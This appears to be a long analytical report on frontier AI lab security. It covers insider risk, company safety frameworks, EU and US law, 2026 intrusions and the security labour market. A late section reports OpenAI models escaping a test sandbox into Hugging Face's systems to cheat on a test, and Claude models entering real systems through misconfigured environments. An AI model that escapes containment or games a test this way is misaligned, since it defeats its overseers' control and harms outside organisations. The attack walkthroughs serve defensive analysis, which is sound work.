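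Foreign ties matter because a government can more easily threaten an employee whose parents live in its territory, but they are very weak evidence that a particular person is a spy. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees have close ties to a hostile state, and that each of them is ten times as likely as a colleague without them to be the one spy. Each of the 1,000 would then have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of being the spy. Alfozan's lawyers said he had travelled to Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. Prosecutors presented his connections there as a reason to keep him in custody, but many immigrants with relatives abroad have similar travel records.

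Laboratories also depend on foreign researchers, who may choose a university or a rival if their employer treats them as suspects. A company can reduce this risk by asking everyone the same questions and presenting some of the questions as an offer of help. An employee has more reason to report a threat against her family if she expects legal and practical support than if she expects to lose her access, and her report is the company's best chance of finding out that someone is coercing her.

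Monitoring may also deter employees from reporting wrongdoing. Collecting internal documents to show a regulator that a model is dangerous leaves much the same records as theft, such as unusual searches, downloads and perhaps a message to an outsider. US law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected violation of the law, but download records don't show whether an employee had that purpose. Even employees who know about the protection may not want to risk a legal dispute with their employer. A laboratory can reduce this deterrent by letting staff contact a regulator or an independent board member through a channel that the security team can't read, and by requiring someone outside that team to approve any search of a named employee's records.

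## What developers promise, what the law requires and what intrusions have shown

No government requires frontier developers to reach a particular RAND security level, so the fullest public statements of what a laboratory will protect, and from whom, come from the laboratory itself. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. In most of these frameworks, the company promises to guard a model's weights more closely once the model's dangerous capabilities reach a set threshold.

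### What five companies promise

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and the Risk Management Framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The dates matter because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026.

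| Company and date | What triggers stronger security | Whom the security should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Criminals, most employees and untargeted state operations |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or improving AI | No RAND level given |
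| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Several "critical capability levels" | About SL2 for most kinds of misuse; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research |
| Meta (February 2025) | A model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons | No RAND level given |
| xAI (August 2025) | No particular threshold | Motivated attackers who don't work for a state |

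Google DeepMind's framework has the most specific targets, though it presents them as recommendations for all frontier developers. It recommends about SL2 for a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A criminal gang that wanted such a model would be more capable than the lone professional that SL2 is meant to stop. Google may well have stronger security in practice, since its security department also protects a much older and larger business, but the framework doesn't commit the company to that.

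OpenAI promises security controls of a "High" standard before it releases a model with High capability. If a model reached the next level, "Critical", OpenAI would stop developing it until it had specified what a Critical standard requires. OpenAI's framework gives examples of High controls, such as restricted access and outside audits, but an outsider can't tell from them whether the controls would stop a criminal gang or only an amateur.

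Meta wrote its framework when it was giving away the weights of its leading models, so its main response to a dangerous model is not to release it and to limit access to a small group of staff. At the highest risk level, Meta would also stop development and protect the weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This wording lets Meta cite cost as a reason for weaker protection, which makes the promise hard to break.

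None of the five unconditionally promises to withstand a leading intelligence agency.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic calls its grades of protection AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 combines a deployment standard, which covers filters and other barriers to misuse, with a security standard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic first applied both standards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company acted in advance because it believed its upcoming models were increasingly likely to need them.

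Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the security standard should protect the weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with similar resources that can build new attacks from unpublished software flaws. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this threshold would add little to the harm these attackers can already do. That is plausible for biological weapons, since a state can run its own weapons laboratory. But a state may also steal a model to catch up in AI, and the standard does not cover targeted theft for that purpose.

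On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic widened the standard's exclusions. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. A sophisticated insider here means someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

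Anthropic called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, objected at the time that outsiders didn't know how many employees could get such access, and that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. His objection is strong because the excluded employees are the ones best placed to take the weights. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders, so a company can meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Measures such as two-party authorisation still apply to these employees, but Anthropic no longer had to show that those measures would be enough.

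In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the measures it planned for ASL-3. They included allowing only approved programs to run on employees' devices and planting fake model weights on the company's systems. Nobody has an honest reason to open the fake files, so any attempt to do so is a fairly reliable warning. The May 2025 policy also estimated that the standard would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees, or 150 to 300 people at a company of 3,000, to work on security or closely related tasks.

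### The 2026 rewrite

Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research would have required at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop theft by states. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still says that such a model, or one that could help expert teams make novel biological or chemical weapons, would probably call for security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. But SL4 is now one of the policy's recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

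Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it says are not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had started on one of them, "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers. Another goal is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for intruders and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

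Anthropic still promises, in some circumstances, to delay "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. The policy doesn't require a delay if the race is close and one competitor has weak protection, which may be the most likely case. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause anyway, and in November 2026 it did delay training its next model.

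The company justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. Google DeepMind likewise argues that one company's security is worth much less if others don't follow. This argument is fairly good for theft, because if a foreign agency can steal a comparable model from a rival at SL2, the main effect of SL4 at Anthropic is that the agency steals from the rival instead.

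However, every company can use the same argument to justify waiting. If each waits for the others, none will reach SL4 or find out how much it would slow research. Waiting is also risky because some SL4 measures need special hardware or redesigned buildings, so a company that begins only when it has evidence about its competitors may develop a dangerous model before these measures are in place.

Before the rewrite, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. On "risk treatment",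 which includes security against theft and safeguards against misuse, the median was 21 percent. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion in that category would have scored 54 percent.

These scores measure what the documents commit companies to do, so a company with excellent security and a vague framework would score badly. The benchmark came from an earlier proposal by SaferAI's own staff, and the researchers accept that low marks are natural in a young field. They gave low marks partly because many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, and promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them. Outsiders can rarely establish afterwards whether a company has kept commitments worded this way. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

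### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way to comply. A company that signs it must set a security goal naming the attackers its measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code's measures include encrypting the model weights, checking the backgrounds of people who could access them, and having independent external reviewers assess the defences. The Code has no general exception for sophisticated insiders, which is in tension with Anthropic's 2025 exclusion of them.

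The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

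California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a promise to meet SL3 is easier to break than a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

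New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. In California, the attorney general enforces the law and the state's emergency services office receives incident reports.

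An official who receives a framework can check whether it covers the required subjects, but finding out whether an intruder could reach the weights requires access to the company's systems and people who know how to attack them. Laws that require independent audits would help only if the auditors had such people. Anthropic's arrangements for outside review have a similar gap, because its policy requires external reviewers to have experience in testing models for dangerous abilities but not in information security. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't assess their results.

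### Intrusions at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

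Under that reasoning, a breach is worth reporting mainly if it exposes customer data. For a frontier developer, a forum where researchers explain their work may be worth more to a thief than a list of customers. The company may also have been wrong about the hacker, since a state can hire a private individual or buy what he has taken.

The second case began on 23 July 2026, when researchers at the security company Hacktron AI found a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal report, the researchers asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 meant for qualified security specialists to write code that would exploit the flaw, and it failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had found a way to exploit the flaw.

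The code gave the researchers access to the forum's server, which held authentication tokens, the strings that keep users signed in. Some tokens belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT. Through an employee's ChatGPT account, the researchers could read files in the monorepo, the company's shared code repository. To prove they had access, they suggested a harmless change to one file, but nobody at OpenAI accepted it. The researchers say they stopped when they realised how sensitive the material was.

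OpenAI thanked the researchers, cancelled the affected tokens and restricted what forum tokens can do. It said its review had found only "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. This is consistent with the researchers' account, because they chose not to look further. But how much they could have read is a better measure of the company's defences than how much they read. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets, though apparently not its weights.

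OpenAI's research code was below SL3 on this route. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, but one flaw in an outside company's forum software was enough to reach the code, because OpenAI's own tokens gave access that a forum user does not need. The operation took a small team about two days, far less effort than RAND assumes an OC3 attacker can make.

The case also shows how AI models can give attackers capabilities that RAND associates with a higher class of attacker. The researchers were skilled, but the hard part of the attack became possible as soon as a better model appeared. The security company ThreatDown told the Journal that criminals sell access to this kind of specialist account for as little as $800, which is within the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for an amateur.

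After the Hacktron and Hugging Face incidents, OpenAI put a quarter of its production engineers on defence and suspended their other projects. Its president, Greg Brockman, said they "found a number of serious issues" and fixed them. The company's response is reassuring, but someone else could have found those issues first.

### Anthropic's suppliers and mistakes

In October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Former members of DOGE, the US government's short-lived cost-cutting department, had founded the company a few months earlier. Yildirim (2026) explains in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents exploited flaws in business software from outside suppliers and found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said that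 the researchers had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes the company as saying that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that it cut off access the same day. The quoted statement does not show how much of the activity the monitoring missed.

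The two companies disagree about how serious this was. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report, Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security. It also says Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done, which broke the rules of Anthropic's reward programme for people who report flaws. Cathedral says it followed normal industry practice by keeping its access to data to a minimum. Both companies had a financial interest in how the incident was seen, since three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for cybersecurity work and Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public.

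Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but said the whole industry struggles with connections of this kind. Anthropic knew about this type of weakness, since its 2026 policy mentions centralised control of third-party applications as a precaution against theft of model weights.

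Some of the Slack messages discussed the company's most advanced models. An assurance that the weights and source code are safe doesn't cover the research knowledge in such messages. A sales department's software can therefore seriously affect a research department's security if both use the same chat service.

Other exposures at Anthropic that year required little or no hacking. In March, Fortune (2026) found internal documents in an unsecured data store. The Spokesman-Review reports that the store contained thousands of files, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Mythos. Anthropic blamed a mistake in setting up its publishing software and said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure or security architecture. Days later, Anthropic accidentally included about 512,000 lines of internal source code in a release of its programming tool, Claude Code. The company called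 this "human error, not a security breach", which was right in the sense that nobody broke in, but competitors could still read the code.

In April, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Ram Varadarajan, the head of a security company, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that this took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

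### Estimates of the level reached

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that Google DeepMind's first framework placed the company at the lowest of the framework's five security levels, though he thought its security was perhaps the best of any AI laboratory. He based his estimate on that document and on what he had seen at OpenAI. Google's levels differed from RAND's.

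*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, puts its fictional leading developer at SL2 on RAND's scale in early 2026. The company is working hard towards SL3 and has barely begun to prepare for attacks by states. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based this estimate on their own judgement of the industry and did not inspect a real company.

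The intrusions of 2026 fit that picture for research code and office systems. They are weaker evidence about weights, because Hacktron and Cathedral did not report trying to take any, and companies guard weights more strictly than chat messages. They are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely publish attacks that fail, although Anthropic did mention several days of failure in Cathedral's case. A fair guess is that a leading laboratory protects its weights at least one level better than its research knowledge, but no public test confirms this.

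### Why the silence about stolen weights proves little

The *International AI Safety Report* states that no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights was known as of December 2025. The leaks that RAND counted do not contradict this, because those models leaked after their developers had given copies to outsiders. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 exposed code, messages, business records and access to a model, but neither the companies nor the intruders have reported that anyone took weights.

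How much the lack of public reports should lower an estimate of the chance of theft depends on who the thief would be. Suppose that, before considering the lack of reports, someone puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights at 20 percent. Suppose also that the victim would have had a 30 percent chance of noticing such a theft, and that a theft it noticed would have had a 50 percent chance of becoming public. A theft would then have had only a 15 percent chance of leading to a public report, so the lack of reports lowers the estimate from 20 percent to about 17.5 percent.

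Criminals, by contrast, usually want money, so they would probably demand a ransom or sell copies, and either could easily become public. If a criminal theft had a 90 percent chance of becoming known, the same silence would lower the estimated probability that one had occurred from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference between the two cases is likely to be real.

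In the known cases, publicity has depended largely on whether those involved chose to disclose the intrusion. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year. Outsiders know what Hacktron and Cathedral found because both wanted credit for it. A foreign intelligence officer would want to keep an intrusion secret, because a victim who learned of it could close the route.

The reporting laws also don't guarantee that the public will learn of a theft, and a company can't report one it hasn't noticed. In California, unauthorized access to weights or their theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft by a foreign agency that hurt no one would not qualify. Signatories to the EU's stricter Code are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days, but the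 AI Office doesn't have to tell the public. Publicly traded American companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, a rule that would apply to Anthropic once its shares trade.

### When the intruder is the company's own model

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, report OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to cheat on the test. No human attacker had directed them. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study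 AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations between April and July 2026 because the test environments were misconfigured. Anthropic temporarily halted some training and tightened its security.

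Ordinary security work assumes that threats come from outside the network or from staff. A model under test is inside the network by design, and the developer may have instructed it to attack something. Background checks and threats of dismissal or prison don't work on a model. Many technical defences still do, but they have to withstand a model that can try thousands of approaches without tiring and may be better at finding software flaws than the people who built the test.

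Detection was slow as well. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, a week after it ended. A security team that has to contain its employer's models needs to recognise an escape within minutes, so it has to watch test environments as closely as the systems that hold the weights. In many companies, the researchers who run the tests also set up those environments, so security staff need the authority to inspect them and to stop a test.

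## What a shortage of security staff means, and how it is measured

AI laboratories need security staff to check applicants, guard model weights and watch models under test. Employers in many industries have complained for years that there are too few security staff. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by a shortage.

A workforce gap is a survey-based estimate of how many more security staff employers say they need than exist. A vacancy is a job that an employer has agreed to pay for but hasn't filled. Economists usually say there is a shortage when employers want to hire more people, at the pay they offer, than are willing to take the job. Higher pay can end a shortage by attracting people from other work or by making some employers give up on hiring. A skill shortage can exist even when there are plenty of security staff overall, because too few of them can do a particular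 task, such as finding flaws in a chip's design. If the skill takes years to learn, higher pay at first mostly moves the same few people between employers.

### One labour market, four answers

Suppose 100 companies in one region employ 400 security staff. Their managers say they need 600 in total. Their budgets pay for 412 posts, so 12 are vacant. Ten of these are ordinary jobs with several qualified applicants each. The other two are for chip specialists, and nobody with that skill is looking for work.

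| Measure | Size of the shortage |
|---|---|
| Workforce gap | 200 people |
| Vacancies | 12 jobs |
| Ordinary jobs that nobody qualified will take at the pay offered | None |
| Jobs that need a skill no available person has | 2 jobs |

Even the 12 vacancies may be little evidence of a shortage. If 12 percent of staff leave each year and each replacement takes three months to find, about 12 of 400 posts will be open at any time, however many people apply.

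Now suppose the companies cut 40 jobs and freeze hiring. The vacancies disappear and 40 people are looking for work. If the managers still think they need 600 people, the workforce gap rises to 240. It would then be accurate to report both that the shortage is growing and that none of the companies is hiring.

### The latest figures

The best-known gap estimates came from ISC2, a non-profit association that certifies security professionals. Its latest workforce study is *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). CyberSeek's *Deciphering the Cybersecurity Job Market* (2025) and CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) count job postings in the United States. CyberSeek is a joint project of NIST, the data company Lightcast and CompTIA, which sells training and certificates. CyberSN is a staffing firm. The UK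 government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) combines surveys with data on job postings and education. ISACA, another professional association that issues certificates, surveys security professionals every year. Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* and ITPro's *Rising threats and under-resourcing for cybersecurity is taking a toll* (2026) report its 2026 results.

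| Source | Period and method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2 | July–August 2025; online survey of 16,029 security staff and managers worldwide | Opinions of the respondent's own team | 34% have the right number of staff; 59% have critical or significant skills needs |
| CyberSeek | 2025; US online job postings over 12 months | Available workers as a share of the jobs employers want to fill | Nearly 500,000 postings; 74% |
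| CyberSN | January–September 2026; US online job postings without duplicates | Number of postings | 235,786, down 26.4% in a year |
| UK government | July–November 2024; telephone surveys of businesses, charities and public bodies, plus other data | One year's shortfall of people entering the field | 3,800 people |
| ISACA | 2026; survey of 1,800 professionals worldwide | Opinions of staffing and funding | 55% underfunded; in Europe, 56% understaffed |

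The 2024 ISC2 study, a survey of 15,852 people, still included an estimate of the global gap. According to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*, ISC2 estimated that 5.5 million people worked in security and 4.8 million more were needed, so the profession would have had to grow by 87 percent to close the gap.

Computer Weekly reports that this gap was 19 percent larger than the year before. The active workforce grew by only 0.1 percent, according to Security Management's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024). Nearly all of the increase in the gap came from ISC2's estimate of the number of workers needed, which rose from 9.5 million to about 10.3 million. Respondents to the same survey blamed staff shortages on a lack of budget. As in the example of the 100 companies, the gap grew while employers were spending less on hiring.

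ISC2 gave no gap estimate in its 2025 study, explaining that respondents in 2024 and 2025 considered missing skills more important than missing people. The share who said their team had the right number of staff rose from 30 to 34 percent, while the share with critical or significant skills needs rose from 44 to 59 percent. The 2025 study came out in December, and the 2026 edition doesn't appear to be out yet. In October 2026, ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, said that hiring needs where AI and security meet remain uncertain (Infosecurity Magazine, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, 2026).

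### What job postings can show

Job postings are better evidence of demand than opinions are, because an employer who posts a job usually intends to pay someone to do it. But employers later cancel some postings, and one posting can lead to several hires or none.

CyberSeek counts postings over a whole year, so it includes jobs that were filled within three weeks. If the average posting stayed open for four months, 500,000 postings a year would mean about 167,000 open jobs on any given day. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* also gives totals for five types of work. These add up to almost 1.3 million, presumably because one job can belong to several types, so the sum would greatly exaggerate demand.

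The ratio of workers to jobs has also changed a lot. It was 69 percent in June 2023, according to Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023). CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* gave 83 percent for the year to January 2024, and the figure for 2025 was 74 percent. The number of trained workers can't rise and fall that quickly, so most of the change probably came from employers posting fewer jobs and then more, or from changes in how CyberSeek counts.

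CyberSN counted fewer job postings in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of any year since its series began in 2023. But 2025 was unusually strong, and Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that postings were only about 4 percent below those of 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) reports that quarterly postings stayed within 1.5 percent of one another through the first three quarters of 2026, so demand may have settled at a lower level. Neither pattern suggests that American employers are trying to hire millions of people.

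In Britain, job postings for core security roles fell by 33 percent in 2024, yet the security workforce grew from about 136,800 to 143,000. Fewer postings therefore don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. Employers may have filled old vacancies, or staff may have changed jobs less often.

The British gap of 3,800 is far smaller than ISC2's 4.8 million, even allowing for the size of the country. It is the number of people the field needed that year beyond those who entered it, equal to 2.7 percent of the workforce. The UK government's *Visual summary of key findings from the cyber security labour market survey* (2025) gives earlier yearly figures of 14,100, then 11,100 and 3,500. Even if none of these shortfalls was made up, the four together would come to 32,500 people, or 23 percent of the workforce. The difference between this and ISC2's 87 percent is mostly due to how each gap is defined.

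### Wishes and budgets

The main objection to measuring the shortage by survey is that respondents report how many people they would like, not how many jobs their employers have budgeted. A manager who says she needs six more analysts doesn't have to name the salary she would pay or what she would give up to afford them. A security team can also always check more systems, so a manager could reasonably give almost any number.

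Many of the people who answer these surveys don't control a budget. In ISC2's 2025 sample, 20 percent made final hiring decisions and 28 percent had no part in hiring. Almost half said they often felt overwhelmed by their workload, which is a good reason to want more colleagues. Respondents may be right about the risk, but someone else often decides whether to spend the money on security or on a new product.

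Turning these answers into a worldwide number adds more uncertainty. ITPro's *Global cyber security skills gap widens to three million* reports that an early ISC2 estimate of a shortage of almost three million workers came from a survey of almost 1,500 people. The later samples are ten times as large, but they consist of people who work in security, so they can't easily represent companies with no security staff.

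Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, a column in ISACA's journal, lists global figures of 2.8 million, 3.5 million, 4 million and 4.8 million. He concludes that nobody knows the exact number but that there are a lot of openings. His list combines "unfilled positions" with ISC2's workforce gap, which is a common mistake. ISC2's method does not show that 4.8 million jobs were open.

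ISC2, ISACA and CompTIA publish these numbers and also sell certificates, which look like a safer investment when the gap is large. This is a reason to prefer figures that can be checked against budgets or actual hires, though it doesn't prove that the published numbers are wrong.

ISC2 can reply that it never claimed to count vacancies. Its account of the 2025 study describes the gap as the "perceived number of additional people needed", based on respondents' answers and other data (ISC2, 2025). It has also stopped publishing the number that attracted the most attention, which is hard to explain if it only wanted large figures. However, reports of missing skills serve a certification body's interests at least as well as reports of missing people, and ISC2 is preparing a new certificate in AI security. SANS, a training company, announced its 2026 survey under the title *The Cybersecurity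 Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS, 2026) and reported that 60 percent of organisations lacked the right skills.

A need can be real even if nobody has budgeted for it. A hospital that can't afford enough nurses still has too few nurses. In ISC2's survey, 72 percent of respondents agreed that cutting security staff significantly raises the risk of a breach. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA says in ITPro's *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* (2026) that boards recognise the importance of security but don't fund it.

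This is a reasonable argument for larger budgets but a poor one for training many more people, because without the larger budgets there would be no jobs for them.

The reasons respondents gave ISC2 for their skills needs suggest that several kinds of shortage exist at once. Thirty percent said their employer couldn't find people with the right skills, 29 percent said it didn't have the budget to hire enough people, and 10 percent said it could find the right people but not afford them. One in five respondents had received no pay rise in the past year, and 57 percent had received a rise of 1 to 9 percent, which gives little sign that employers were competing hard for security staff in general. They could still have been competing fiercely for a few specialists, which figures for all respondents might not show.

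### Why beginners struggle while senior posts stay open

Few security jobs are open to beginners. CyberSN classed 9.5 percent of American postings in 2026 as entry-level. The share was 24.1 percent in governance, risk and compliance, but only 7.3 percent in defence, the hands-on work of running and monitoring security systems.

In Britain, the share of postings for people with less than a year's experience fell from 25 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2024, while total postings also fell. Applying these shares to the number of core postings gives roughly 10,600 entry-level postings in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024, a drop of almost half. The UK government estimates that about 6,000 graduates, 2,500 people from certificate courses and private training, and 600 apprentices enter the field each year, which makes 9,100 newcomers for about 5,500 suitable postings. Some graduate schemes hire many people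 through one posting, so there may be more jobs per newcomer than these figures suggest. Still, the gap helps explain why beginners and employers describe the same market so differently.

Employers mostly want people who have done the work before. Almost two-thirds of core British postings asked for two to six years of experience. Only 15 percent of recruits at British security companies were starting their careers, while 52 percent already worked in security. In ISACA's 2026 survey, 62 percent of respondents named previous security experience as a factor in judging applicants, down from 73 percent in 2024. Only 34 percent named formal credentials, so a certificate alone often doesn't get a beginner hired.

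People often come to entry-level security jobs from other work. More than half of ISC2's respondents came from general IT work, and only 3 percent came through internships or apprenticeships. Someone who has run a company's network for three years already knows what normal traffic looks like, which is hard to learn from a course. This route works well for people with IT jobs, but graduates who have trained only in security have to compete with them.

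Employers could give people the experience they ask for by training them, but many have cut back on training. ISACA (2025) found that 29 percent of organisations trained staff from other departments to move into security, down from 41 percent a year earlier. A quarter of ISC2's respondents said their teams lacked the time or resources to train security staff.

Part of the problem is that an employer who pays for training may not benefit from it. Suppose a company spends $40,000 of its senior engineers' time teaching a beginner, who leaves after two years for a rival that pays $20,000 more. Each company therefore prefers to let others train beginners, though all of them would have more applicants with experience if they all did it. This worry is realistic, since about half of organisations in ISACA's 2025 survey said they struggled to keep security staff.

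Budget cuts strengthen the preference for experienced staff. A manager who can fill only one of three empty posts will probably choose someone who can work alone from the first week. A beginner would take time from colleagues already covering the other two posts. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 36 percent of respondents reported budget cuts in the past year and 24 percent reported layoffs in security. Hiring freezes affected 49 percent of organisations with at least 10,000 employees, which are probably the best places to train beginners because they have enough senior staff to supervise. Layoffs also put experienced people on the job market, and some will apply for junior posts.

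AI may remove some of the work that beginners used to learn from. ISC2's respondents most often named network monitoring as the area that AI tools would improve fastest. Sorting through alerts teaches new analysts which ones matter. Most respondents expected AI to create new roles rather than eliminate security jobs, but those roles may not suit beginners.

Entry-level security posts can take months to fill even when there are plenty of applicants. *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that 38 percent of respondents to ISACA's 2025 survey said entry-level posts took three to six months to fill, and 39 percent said the same of other posts. An employer may wait months for approval, ask for experience that a beginner can't have, or receive hundreds of applications and have no good way to choose among them. Some applicants also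 lack the skills the job needs. In 2026, 47 percent of ISACA's respondents named incident response, the work of dealing with a break-in, as a gap among recent graduates.

### How long a shortage of experts lasts

Entry-level hiring today limits how many experts with eight years of experience there can be eight years from now. Suppose 1,000 beginners enter the field each year and 5 percent of those remaining in each group leave annually. After eight years, about 660 of each group remain. If employers halve their intake for three years, there will be about 1,000 fewer new experts by the time all three groups reach that stage. Higher pay at that point might persuade some people to delay retirement or return to the field, but beginners would still need eight years to gain the same experience.

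The shortage can end much sooner if people from related jobs can learn the skill, because employers willing to train them don't have to wait for today's students. An experienced software engineer might need two years to become good at finding security flaws in code, because she already knows how programs work. At British security companies, 28 percent of recruits came from jobs outside security.

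For some skills, however, this shortcut hardly exists. RAND's higher security levels require an AI laboratory's staff to deal with intruders from a foreign intelligence agency. This is difficult to learn at an organization that such intruders don't attack, or one that never notices them. A shortage of people with these skills could last a decade or more, even if the field as a whole has too many applicants.

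Few people can have long experience in a new specialty such as AI security, because the systems they would protect have existed for only a few years. In CyberSN's data, postings for AI security engineers more than tripled in 2026, to about 2,400, or 1 percent of the American total. An employer who insists on long experience may keep a post open indefinitely, but could fill it much sooner by accepting a good cloud security engineer.

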